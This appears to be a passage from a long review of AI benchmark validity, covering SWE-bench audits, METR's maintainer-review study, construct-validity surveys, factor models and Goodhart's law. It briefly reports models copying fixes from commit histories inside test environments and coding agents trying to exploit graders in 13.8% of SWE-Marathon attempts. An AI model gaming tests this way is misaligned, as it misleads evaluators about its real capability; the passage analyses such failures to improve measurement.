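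Some of the broken tasks have overly strict tests or vague or misleading descriptions, which tend to lower scores. Others have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents for 4.1%. The true figure may be higher because the automated filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are less likely to reveal tasks that models pass too easily.

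The best score, 80.3%, is higher than the share of tasks that OpenAI considers sound, which is 65.9% by the engineers' count. Even if the top model solved all of the sound tasks, at least 14 points of its score came from broken ones. Tasks with weak tests could account for about 9 of those points. The other 5 or more must have come from tasks whose main fault should have made them harder to pass. The model may have remembered the fixes or guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code, and some of these tasks may be less broken than the engineers thought.

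Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports. These records of past changes were available inside the test environment. Copying from them would work equally well on new tasks that came with their histories, so a gain that depends on it is a construct failure rather than test-set overfitting.

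Scale AI does not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. Deng and colleagues had acknowledged in their original paper that a correct solution might fail the tests. In February, before the audit, the maintainers of Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* code removed some outdated or unintended tests, including ones that worked only in 2025.

Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that outsiders can't recalculate scores on the sound tasks alone because OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task. He wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that includes review results, the hidden requirements in the tests and a second score for any cleaner subset. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned signs of memorisation in footnotes to their Pro scores in 2026 but kept reporting the scores.

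### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

Even a sound test checks only what a patch does when it runs. Maintainers also care whether other people can read the code and whether it follows the project's conventions. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether maintainers would accept AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified issues.

Four active maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches from five models, covering 95 issues. They decided whether to merge each patch or request changes, without being told who or what wrote it. Of these patches, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests. In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests.

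Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

The average test score was 34.9 points above the raw acceptance rate and 24.2 points above the adjusted one. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues, and that maintainers would have merged patches for about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about four in ten of the patches that passed, slightly fewer than the "roughly half" in METR's summary.

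The baseline is imprecise because it rests on only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since those patches were already in the projects' code. If so, the baseline is too high and the adjustment is too small. But the gap is too large for noise in the maintainers' decisions to explain all of it.

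METR's assumption about failed patches is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI had found unfair tests in most of the problems it audited. Both results can be right, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed and judged whether the tests could reject a correct solution. METR's maintainers instead judged actual patches, many of which may have been wrong even if the tests were unfair. METR's sample was also small and not random. If the tests rejected more valid patches than METR assumed, the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

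### Why maintainers rejected patches

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some patches did not properly fix the issue, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's standards. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Claude models.

How much these rejections count against SWE-bench depends on what people take it to measure. If a patch passes the tests but leaves the bug in place, the tests were too weak under any interpretation. A clumsy patch that fixes the bug counts as a success if the construct is resolving issues, but not if it is producing code that a project can use. METR's headline figure combines these cases, and it mainly refutes the claim that a model that scores 60% can do 60% of a maintainer's incoming work.

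METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments, and METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the problems. The conditions were also artificial, since the maintainers looked at old issues without their usual automatic checks. METR made acceptance easier by asking them to ignore the lack of new tests in the AI patches.

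### Scores and approval over time

Maintainers' approval rose along with the test scores, but METR estimates that it rose 9.6 points a year more slowly. The standard error is 5.5 points, so chance could explain the difference. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference is 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, approval rose faster than the score.

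Even if maintainers always accepted the same share of passing patches, approval would rise more slowly in percentage points than the test score. The oldest model passed the tests on 30 issues and the newest on 63, a rise of about 35 percentage points in about 15 months. If the adjusted acceptance rate had stayed at 58% of passing patches, approval would have risen by about 20 points. That is about 12 points a year slower than the score, a slightly larger difference than METR measured. METR's data therefore give no sign that a passing score became less informative over this period. They show a large gap between scores and approval, but approval rose along with the score.

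METR also converted both results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to complete tasks at which the model would succeed half the time.

| Model | Horizon, judged by tests | Horizon, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
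| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

By this measure, the tests overstated the newest model's horizon about sixfold. GPT-5 ranked second on the tests, but maintainers rated it level with the oldest model. However, METR had to extrapolate these figures because most Verified tasks are of similar length, and it draws no conclusion from them about the rate of progress.

The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced it. Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, has said that rapid progress can quickly close even large gaps of this kind (quoted in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*). Later models may well write patches that maintainers accept far more often, but a higher test score alone would not show this.

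### Newer benchmarks

Testing agents on private code can avoid contamination. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a test built from 65 changes that the company's engineers had merged, nearly all from one private codebase of 43 million lines. Snowflake's own agent, built on Claude Opus 5, did best, solving 62 of the 65 in at least one of three attempts. Since the code is private, the agent is unlikely to have succeeded by memorising the fixes. But a user without the hidden tests would not know which of the three attempts to keep. Success was again defined as passing the tests, so the result leaves METR's question open.

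Weak tests remain common in training data for coding models. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* audited three public collections of software tasks and found that nearly a third of the tasks accept a wrong patch. Removing these tasks or strengthening their tests improved the trained models' accuracy on other tasks. Weak tests reward a model for some incomplete fixes during training, which is one way the share of bad patches that pass a benchmark could grow.

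Agents also look for shortcuts in much longer tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks on which agents process an average of 27 million tokens per attempt. It reports that agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks and tried to exploit the environment or the grading program in 13.8% of attempts. People attacked the tests in advance, and the benchmark has several layers of checks to stop such attempts from succeeding.

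Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* tries to grade more of what maintainers look for. Its instructions read like ordinary messages from a colleague, and an AI agent writes tests to suit each submitted solution, so a valid patch does not have to use particular function names. It also combines test results with measures of code quality based on each project's practices. These changes address both narrow tests and the clumsy code that METR's maintainers rejected, but only a comparison with maintainers' decisions could show whether the new score predicts them better.

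## Measuring construct validity across many benchmarks

In the cases so far, researchers examined a particular benchmark because they suspected it was flawed. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduce language-model benchmarks to see how often they defined a construct and gave reasons to think the benchmark measured it.

### The review of 445 papers

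Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 2,189 had the word "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini screened them for relevance, which left 522. A team of 29 specialists then read those and kept the 445 that presented a new or substantially changed benchmark.

One reviewer answered a long questionnaire about each paper, covering the construct, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. A second reviewer also reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This agreement is only moderate, so the percentages are approximate.

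| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the construct | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence or argument that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Reused data from earlier benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Used human exams or other existing material | 38.2% |
| Compared results with those of similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Reviewers judged about half of the definitions to be contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Reused material can also have features that don't suit a benchmark's purpose. The AIME mathematics contest bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's score on it is weak evidence of how well the model handles harder numbers.

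The review shows how often authors report certain checks, but not how many benchmarks are invalid. A test of reading handwritten digits hardly needs an argument that it measures that skill. A paper can also argue well for a benchmark that turns out to have serious faults, as happened with MultiNLI. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it counts an obscure benchmark as much as a famous one.

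Reviewers found the claims in about 96% of papers consistent with the authors' own definition of the construct. Overclaiming may therefore come more from broad definitions, or from people who later cite the scores, than from authors who forget what they set out to measure.

### Convergent, discriminant and criterion validity

Psychologists have standard ways to check a test against other measurements. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, can illustrate three of them. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, but a model that assumes men are stronger will pick John.

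- **Convergent validity:** models should rank on BBQ much as they do on other tests of bias.
- **Discriminant validity:** BBQ's ranking should be less like the rankings on tests of something else, such as reasoning.
- **Criterion validity:** BBQ scores should predict a separate outcome that people care about, called the criterion. This might be whether a model rates identical job applications differently when the applicant's name changes.

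Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to make the first two kinds of check. BBQ accuracy did badly on both. Its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its average correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues suggest that a model might choose John through poor reasoning as well as through prejudice.

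BBQ also has questions where the passage supplies the answer, and these seem likelier than ambiguous ones like the gym question to be the main reason BBQ accuracy behaves like a reasoning test. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that scores on the answerable questions correlate at 0.77 with general capability, while scores on the ambiguous questions correlate at −0.37. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result, so a model could look fairer just because it is better at reading comprehension.

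Evidence comparing benchmark scores with an external criterion is much rarer. METR's comparison of SWE-bench scores with maintainers' decisions is one example. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, but this figure includes 119 papers whose benchmark the reviewers already considered realistic, and only 23 papers made an actual comparison.

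### Two tests that agree because some models are stronger

BBQ is unusual among bias benchmarks, but discriminant validity is a general problem for capability benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that reasoning benchmarks correlate with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as benchmarks of the same kind correlate with one another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

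An invented example shows how unrelated skills can produce such figures. Four small models and four large ones take a geography quiz and a coding test:

| Model | Size | Geography | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 40% | 20% |
| B | Small | 40% | 30% |
| C | Small | 50% | 20% |
| D | Small | 50% | 30% |
| E | Large | 70% | 60% |
| F | Large | 70% | 70% |
| G | Large | 80% | 60% |
| H | Large | 80% | 70% |

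Across all eight models, the geography and coding scores have a correlation of 0.92, but the correlation is zero within both the small group and the large group. Model size has a correlation of 0.95 with the geography score and 0.97 with the coding score. The product of these is 0.92, which is the correlation to expect if size is all that the two tests have in common.

Suppose the models take a second coding test, and each scores five points lower than on the first. Scores on the two tests are perfectly correlated, even among models of the same size. Someone who claims that a benchmark measures coding, and not just general strength, needs to show this kind of correlation.

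Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates, like a wide range of model sizes, raises correlations between benchmark scores, because a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost anything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible causes of these correlations, either one underlying ability that improves everything or many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time. Both would produce much the same benchmark scores. The post finds a slight sign of separate abilities in Anthropic's Claude models, which did better on agentic tasks, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics, than their overall level would predict.

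### A latent factor model that includes size

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, who also worked on the review, tries to separate size from capability statistically. It starts from the latent factor model:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's benchmark scores, and f is a shorter list of its unobserved capabilities, or factors. The loadings in L measure how strongly each score depends on each factor, and e covers noise and effects specific to a single test. It is convergent evidence if two mathematics tests load heavily on the same factor, and discriminant evidence if a history quiz loads on it only weakly.

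An ordinary factor model sees only the scores. When large models do better at everything, its main factor may be little more than size under another name. Kearns therefore lets each capability depend on n, the number of parameters in the model:

f = w log n + u

The numbers in w are the rates at which each capability grows with size, and u is the part that size does not explain. Kearns also rescaled the scores, because accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve that starts at chance level and flattens near 100%.

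The data cover 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language problems such as counting objects, spotting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part of each score that model size predicts. Unlike in the invented example, a good deal of agreement remains among models of similar size. It could come from a real general ability, but also from better training data or more practice with multiple-choice questions.

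On the raw scores, the ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation the tasks share. In Kearns's full model, which rescales the scores and includes size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that size created the illusion of a dominant factor. But the thesis also reports a version with rescaled scores and no information about size, and its three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%. Rescaling the scores therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made hardly any difference.

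The other results are also mixed. Including size improved two statistics that weigh a model's fit against its complexity, but slightly worsened the measures of fit alone. Kearns also tested whether the factors could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis, using the lower 80% of scores to predict the top 20%. The full model beat an existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.47 for the existing method. This difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single task.

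The three main factors have plausible interpretations. Simple counting and parsing load on one, sarcasm and common sense on another, and multi-step problems on the third. However, Kearns interpreted them after seeing which tasks grouped together, and every task was multiple choice and came from the same collection. The method is useful for finding which scores correlate. To claim that a factor is, say, multi-step reasoning, one would also need to predict which other tests should depend on it and then check those predictions.

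### From a score to a claim about a task

Correlations are one kind of evidence for such a claim, and Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how to combine them with other kinds. They follow the argument-based account of validity, which Michael Kane developed for educational tests. A researcher first states exactly what she wants to infer from a score, then lists conditions under which the inference holds. She gathers evidence for and against each condition and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

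For claims about a task, they divide the inference into three steps, which roughly match the internal, external and content validity described earlier:

| Step | From | To | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Test score | Population accuracy | The examples are independent of the model, are independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | Population accuracy | Other relevant benchmarks | Results hold up on related problems and data, and one metric is informative about others |
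| Conceptualization | Results across benchmarks | The task itself | The learning problem describes the task, the data represent its range, and the metric reflects success |

The claim that GPT-4o can reason through several steps because it scored 93% on GSM8K depends partly on whether that score generalizes to new problems. It does generalize, since the model scored almost the same on GSM1k's newly written problems.

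GPT-4o did well on most of the altered problems in GSM-Symbolic but much worse on those with an irrelevant clause, though some of those problems may have been misleading. The evidence therefore supports a claim about ordinary school word problems better than one about problems in general.

The inference to reasoning itself is the weakest. GSM8K's scoring checks only the final answer. The benchmark's creators attribute its difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and the score doesn't show how much each contributes. In their worked example, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but want more clarity when people use it to draw conclusions about logical reasoning.

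The narrowed claim is that GPT-4o could solve about nine in ten school word problems like those in GSM8K. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that strong evidence for generalization can't make up for missing evidence at a later step in the argument. For an abstract capability like reasoning, they also require a plausible theory of the capability, such as a nomological network, and a test that samples the behaviour the theory links to it.

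### Constructs without an agreed definition

Researchers do not agree on what reasoning is, so one could object that a measure of it can't be valid or invalid. The disagreement does make correlations between benchmarks ambiguous. Desai and colleagues point out that if two reasoning benchmarks rank models differently, one may be faulty, or each may be a good test of a different thing that people call reasoning.

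Benchmark makers can avoid much of this by defining a narrower construct. Evidence can refute the claim that a model "solves school word problems with up to eight steps", however reasoning is defined. But readers can no longer use the score to answer the broader question, which is often the one they care about.

Some constructs are also mixtures whose parts need not correlate. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, adds up five signs such as pulse and breathing, and the score would not be flawed if these varied independently. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of benchmarks had a construct with several parts. Low correlations between the parts are therefore not enough to show that such a benchmark is invalid. Desai and colleagues make the same point about their safety benchmarks, many of which agreed only weakly with others in the same category.

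### Benchmarks that share a fault

High correlations can mislead as well, because two benchmarks may contain the same artifact, as SNLI and MultiNLI did.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking for this by measuring each of several constructs with several methods, then seeing whether scores agree more when they share a construct or a method. Desai and colleagues adapted the idea to existing benchmarks, which do not cover every combination of construct and method. A shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared construct did. When they distinguished benchmarks only by whether a language model graded them, a shared construct no longer predicted greater agreement.

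The bias benchmarks showed the same pattern. BBQ's gender questions ranked models more like its race questions did than like another benchmark's gender questions did, although two measures of gender bias should produce similar rankings. Some of this similarity between gender and race results may be legitimate, since a model's treatment of the two could have common causes, but the result is poor evidence that the benchmarks measure gender bias specifically.

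A factor model alone can't distinguish a shared ability from a shared artifact, because both raise the correlations between benchmarks. Adding more benchmarks of the same type only makes the resulting factor look better established. Researchers need tests that differ in format and origin, or an outside criterion that the artifact can't affect.

### The cost of an outside criterion

Such criteria are expensive because they may require the time of doctors or software maintainers. Even comparing existing benchmarks took Desai and colleagues about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors. Direct measures are also noisy. If two maintainers' ratings of the same patches correlate at only 0.5, even a perfect test of patch quality would correlate at only about √0.5, or 0.71, with either maintainer's ratings. A modest correlation with real use may therefore reflect inconsistent judges more than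 a bad benchmark.

Researchers can estimate and allow for this noise by having several people judge the same work. Measuring performance on the real task is expensive, but they don't need to do it for every model. They can test a varied sample of models on both the benchmark and the real task, rely on benchmark scores after that, and repeat the comparison when new kinds of models appear. Checks against other benchmarks are cheaper. Desai and colleagues have published their models' answers and scores, so the makers of a new benchmark can run some of the same models on it and see which existing tests it most resembles.

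## Whether small overfitting is evidence against Goodhart's law

Thousands of researchers competed on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for years with the test data publicly available, yet the rebuilt test sets showed little adaptive overfitting. This is good evidence against one version of Goodhart's law, that competing on a test must make its scores uninformative about accuracy on new examples of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence about whether competition makes accuracy a worse measure of the capability people care about.

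### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

Moritz Hardt makes the best-known case for benchmarks, in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and his book of the same title. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He accepts the critics' charges, writing that "all of this is true", but is puzzled that benchmarks worked anyway. According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked their test sets in a vault, but they put them on the internet.

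His argument has three parts. First, ImageNet guided improvements for nearly a decade under intense commercial competition. Second, model rankings carried over to new test sets and to quite different sets of web images. Third, progress in AI is real, so if the field advanced mainly through leaderboard competition, benchmarks must have worked in some sense.

The third part is the weakest, because faster computers and more data also drove that progress, and we can't know how the field would have progressed in the 2010s without leaderboards. Hardt calls it a hindsight observation and thinks the field avoided the consequences of its habits mostly by luck. He also defends only rankings, since scores don't carry over from one dataset to another.

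His group has a theoretical reason to expect rankings to be robust. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, if annotators are unreliable, the best way to rank models is to label many items once each rather than a few items several times. Random mistakes do little harm to rankings because, like SWE-bench tests with constant error rates, they narrow the gap between two models without reversing it. But this reasoning holds only if the mistakes are random, and ImageNet's were partly predictable, so models learned to predict them.

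Hardt thinks language models have weakened the old protections in three ways:

- **Unequal preparation.** As with GSM8K, a worse model may lead simply because it has had more practice, unless every model gets the same practice before the test.
- **Combined rankings.** Benchmarks now merge many tasks into one ranking, which makes the order sensitive to irrelevant changes.
- **Judges weaker than the models.** As models overtake human evaluators, researchers turn to other models as judges, and these favour their own answers. Statistical corrections exist, but when the new model is at least as good as the judge, the best of them is worth no more than doubling the number of human labels.

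The problem with combined rankings is that adding models can reverse the order of two existing ones, even if neither has changed. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by average rank over three tasks. Model A beats Model B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weak models join. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads.

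Replacing old questions with harder ones does not reliably solve the problem. Hardt's group proved that when benchmark makers keep adding questions that current models get wrong, progress can stall after a few rounds. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an October interview, sums up his view of today's benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". The evidence that overfitting is small therefore comes mainly from conditions that Hardt, its best-known defender, thinks have largely disappeared.

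### Raji and colleagues' critique

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object instead, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, that no dataset can measure general ability in vision or language, for much the same reason that no museum can hold the world. Their title comes from a children's book about a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms hold arbitrary collections, including one entirely of carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

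DARPA's Common Task Framework covered narrow tasks such as speech recognition, where researchers could compare the dataset with the task. Researchers made much broader claims for later benchmarks. One of ImageNet's creators described it as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects", and the GLUE paper presented its collection of language tasks as a test of general-purpose language understanding. Raji and colleagues object that such collections contain whatever tasks were convenient, and argue that a test of general ability should take its tasks from a theory of that ability.

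Arbitrary selection is a stronger complaint against a dataset than finite size. A poll of 1,000 voters can represent a country because pollsters can draw them at random from a known population. But nobody has a list of all visual tasks to draw from, or an agreed way to weight them.

If Raji and colleagues are right, a perfectly accurate score can be used to support a false claim. A model might have a population accuracy of exactly 90% on ImageNet and still lack general vision. The claim that its score shows general vision would have been just as false before anyone had competed on ImageNet, so this problem is not Goodhart's law in the strict sense. Competition can make the problem worse by drawing effort away from whatever the benchmark leaves out.

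Defenders and critics of benchmarks hold compatible positions. In the Stanford AIMS Lab essay *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo argues that defenders value benchmarks as a guide to improvement, while critics attack their use as proof that a system is ready. He cites Raji and colleagues as the classic statement that benchmarks are broken. This is slightly unfair, because they explicitly say they don't deny that benchmarks are useful.

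Koyejo also points out that the two uses put different people at risk. A developer who follows a misleading score wastes a training run, but if a system passes a test it should have failed, its users suffer. Companies also have a strong reason to optimise for a score once a regulator writes it into a rule. The good record of academic leaderboards is weak evidence about what would happen in that case.

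### Four types of Goodhart effect

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), distinguish four mechanisms. Each has a counterpart in benchmarking:

| Type | What goes wrong | Benchmark example | Would fresh examples from the same source reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for error in the score | The model at the top of a leaderboard was partly lucky | Yes |
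| Extremal | A link that held for ordinary scores breaks at extreme ones | Among the better ImageNet models, higher accuracy brings almost no gain in grading photographs of retinas | No |
| Causal | Score and capability had a common cause, and someone raises the score by another route | Practice with multiple-choice questions raises a score without adding knowledge | No |
| Adversarial | People with goals of their own exploit the measure | A developer trains a model on the test answers | Yes, but not for every exploit |

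In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the regressional effect. Their snapshot of SWE-bench Verified covered 173 models and 500 tasks, and two models tied for first place at 79.2%. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random and each time compared the winner's score on those tasks with its score on all 500. After scaling the difference to the full number of tasks, they estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to the top score. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

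Test-set overfitting can inflate scores even if nobody cheats or sees the questions, so private benchmarks have the same problem. The inflation is fairly easy to reduce by adding tasks. It shrinks with the square root of their number, so a test four times as long would halve it.

An adversarial effect can be much larger. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studies leaderboards that rank chatbots by people's preferences between pairs of answers. Adding ten copies of a carefully chosen model to the pool typically lifted another model by one to seven places, and lifted one from 19th to 4th. The promoted model did not change, so this is neither test-set overfitting nor a gain in population accuracy. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses a more familiar manipulation, in which a developer trains on some of the test datasets, as interference in an election where the benchmark's tasks are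 the voters and its models are the candidates.

The four types don't correspond one-to-one with the two failures. The "error" in a regressional effect may be luck, which fresh examples would remove, or a difference between accuracy and capability that would persist on fresh examples. The earlier worked example was a regressional construct failure, because choosing the model with the highest population accuracy meant preferring one that followed a cue over an equally skilled one that ignored it.

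A single case can also fit more than one type of Goodhart's law. The boosting attack with random answer sheets is adversarial in purpose and regressional in how it works. The flat results on retinal photographs look extremal but could be causal if researchers reached the highest ImageNet scores with techniques that help only on web pictures.

### The strong version of Goodhart's law

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, treats overfitting as one case of a more general problem in his essay *Too Much Efficiency Makes Everything Worse* (2022). Under his "strong version" of Goodhart's law, optimising a measure effectively enough makes the thing people care about worse, as well as making the measure less informative.

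Sohl-Dickstein starts with ordinary neural network training. Early on, a network's errors on its training examples and on new examples fall together. If training continues, errors on the training examples may keep falling while errors on new examples begin to rise. He sees the same pattern when schools teach to a standardised test at the expense of the skills it is meant to measure.

In both failures, a measure and a goal may rise together for a while and then diverge. In test-set overfitting the measure is the score and the goal is population accuracy, while in a construct failure population accuracy is the measure and the capability is the goal. The replications suggest that the score and population accuracy had barely begun to diverge on the benchmarks they covered.

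Sohl-Dickstein suggests borrowing remedies from machine learning, such as adding noise or stopping early. Some leaderboards already do something similar, blurring or withholding scores to protect population accuracy. Protecting a capability this way is harder because someone has to notice when it stops improving, and few benchmarks come with an independent measure of it.

Most of the benchmark evidence fits the ordinary version of the law better than the strong one. As ImageNet accuracy rose, models barely improved at grading retinal images, but they did not get worse. Declines are rarer, though one small medical model improved on exam questions and got worse on hospital records. Sohl-Dickstein could reply that optimisation has not yet gone far enough in the other cases, but he could say that about almost any result.

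### Specialising without leaked questions

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a capability could decline even if no test question leaks. In the paper's setup, an evaluator announces how it will score models, and a developer then builds the model it expects to score best. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society.

Their simulations give each model a fixed capacity to divide among skills, so that the squares of its skill levels add up to at most 1. Suppose two skills matter equally and the benchmark tests only one. Leaving out some details of the scoring, the developer's choice looks like this:

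| | Tested skill | Untested skill | Benchmark score | Average of both skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced model | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Specialised model | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Specialising raises the score by 0.29 and lowers the average by 0.21. The model would keep its higher score on new questions testing the same skill, because it really is better at that skill.

Truong and colleagues prove that for any fixed, published set of tasks and any scoring rule, there is some combination of missing tasks for which the developer's best choice is bad for society. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how large the loss is in practice.

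They propose keeping the tasks private and testing each model on a random one. A developer who can't predict the task has to prepare for everything it thinks might come up. The loss to society is then at most

4 × B × D

B is the largest possible difference between two models' results on a task. D runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the developer's expectations about the test differ from what matters to society. The guarantee is fairly weak because the loss can never exceed B anyway, so the formula is informative only when D is below 0.25. A developer who expects the test to include only fashionable tasks would still neglect the others.

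A score from one task is also very noisy. Testing on k tasks each round divides the variance by about k but shows the developer more of what the evaluator cares about. After t rounds, the upper bound on the loss is proportional to kt/(kt + N), where N is the number of tasks that exist. With 400 tasks and 100 rounds, this fraction is 0.2 if the evaluator uses one task a round and 0.5 if it uses four.

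The evaluator can counter this by finding neglected tasks, for instance from users' reports of failures, and adding them to the test. In simulations based on 48 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the loss kept growing without these additions but eventually fell with them. Real evaluators may add tasks too slowly. Truong and colleagues note that HELM's makers added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

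The model's most questionable assumption is that capacity is fixed. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, and a larger or better-trained model can improve at both tested and untested skills. A developer who neglects an untested skill might therefore slow progress on it without reversing it. The model shows that specialisation could do harm without contamination, but measuring that harm would require results on skills that developers did not expect to be tested.

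Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from checking it for faults. The related paper *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* by Truong, Wang and colleagues recommends hiding the questions and publishing the design. It cites the SAT, the American university entrance exam, whose makers keep current questions secret but publish studies of how well scores predict university grades.

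### GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 shows how heavy optimisation affects hidden questions. The benchmark is meant to test how well a system learns something unfamiliar, using interactive puzzles whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, keeps the puzzles used for official scores private. When the foundation introduced the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every puzzle, while the leading models scored under 1%.

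In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. ARC Prize verified the 100% result, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's account in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Developers call such a setup a harness. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* explains that a harness assembles prompts, gives the model tools, manages its memory and recovers from errors. The 30-point difference shows how much a score can depend on how these things are done, so the 100% is a result for the model and harness together.

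The gap between the two scores does not show that the model had memorised the puzzles, since memorised solutions should have helped on both setups. Nor does it make 70.3% the model's true ability. The standard harness may lack ways of keeping notes that the model would have in ordinary use, in which case the lower score is too low. If the adapted harness instead contains methods that suit only these puzzles, the higher score overstates the model's general learning ability. Running both harnesses on other unfamiliar tasks would help settle this.

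The difference also matters for rankings. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, beating GPT-6.2 Astra on that setup. Comparing Fable's 79% with the 100% Astra scored on a different setup would reverse their order.

Even on the standard setup, the best score rose by more than 70 points in eight months. The puzzles were hidden, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the rise, and models have almost certainly become far better at puzzles of this type. But developers knew the type and could practise on similar puzzles. Finding out whether the models also became better at learning unfamiliar things in general would require tests that developers had less chance to prepare for.

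### Choosing among models and training on a proxy

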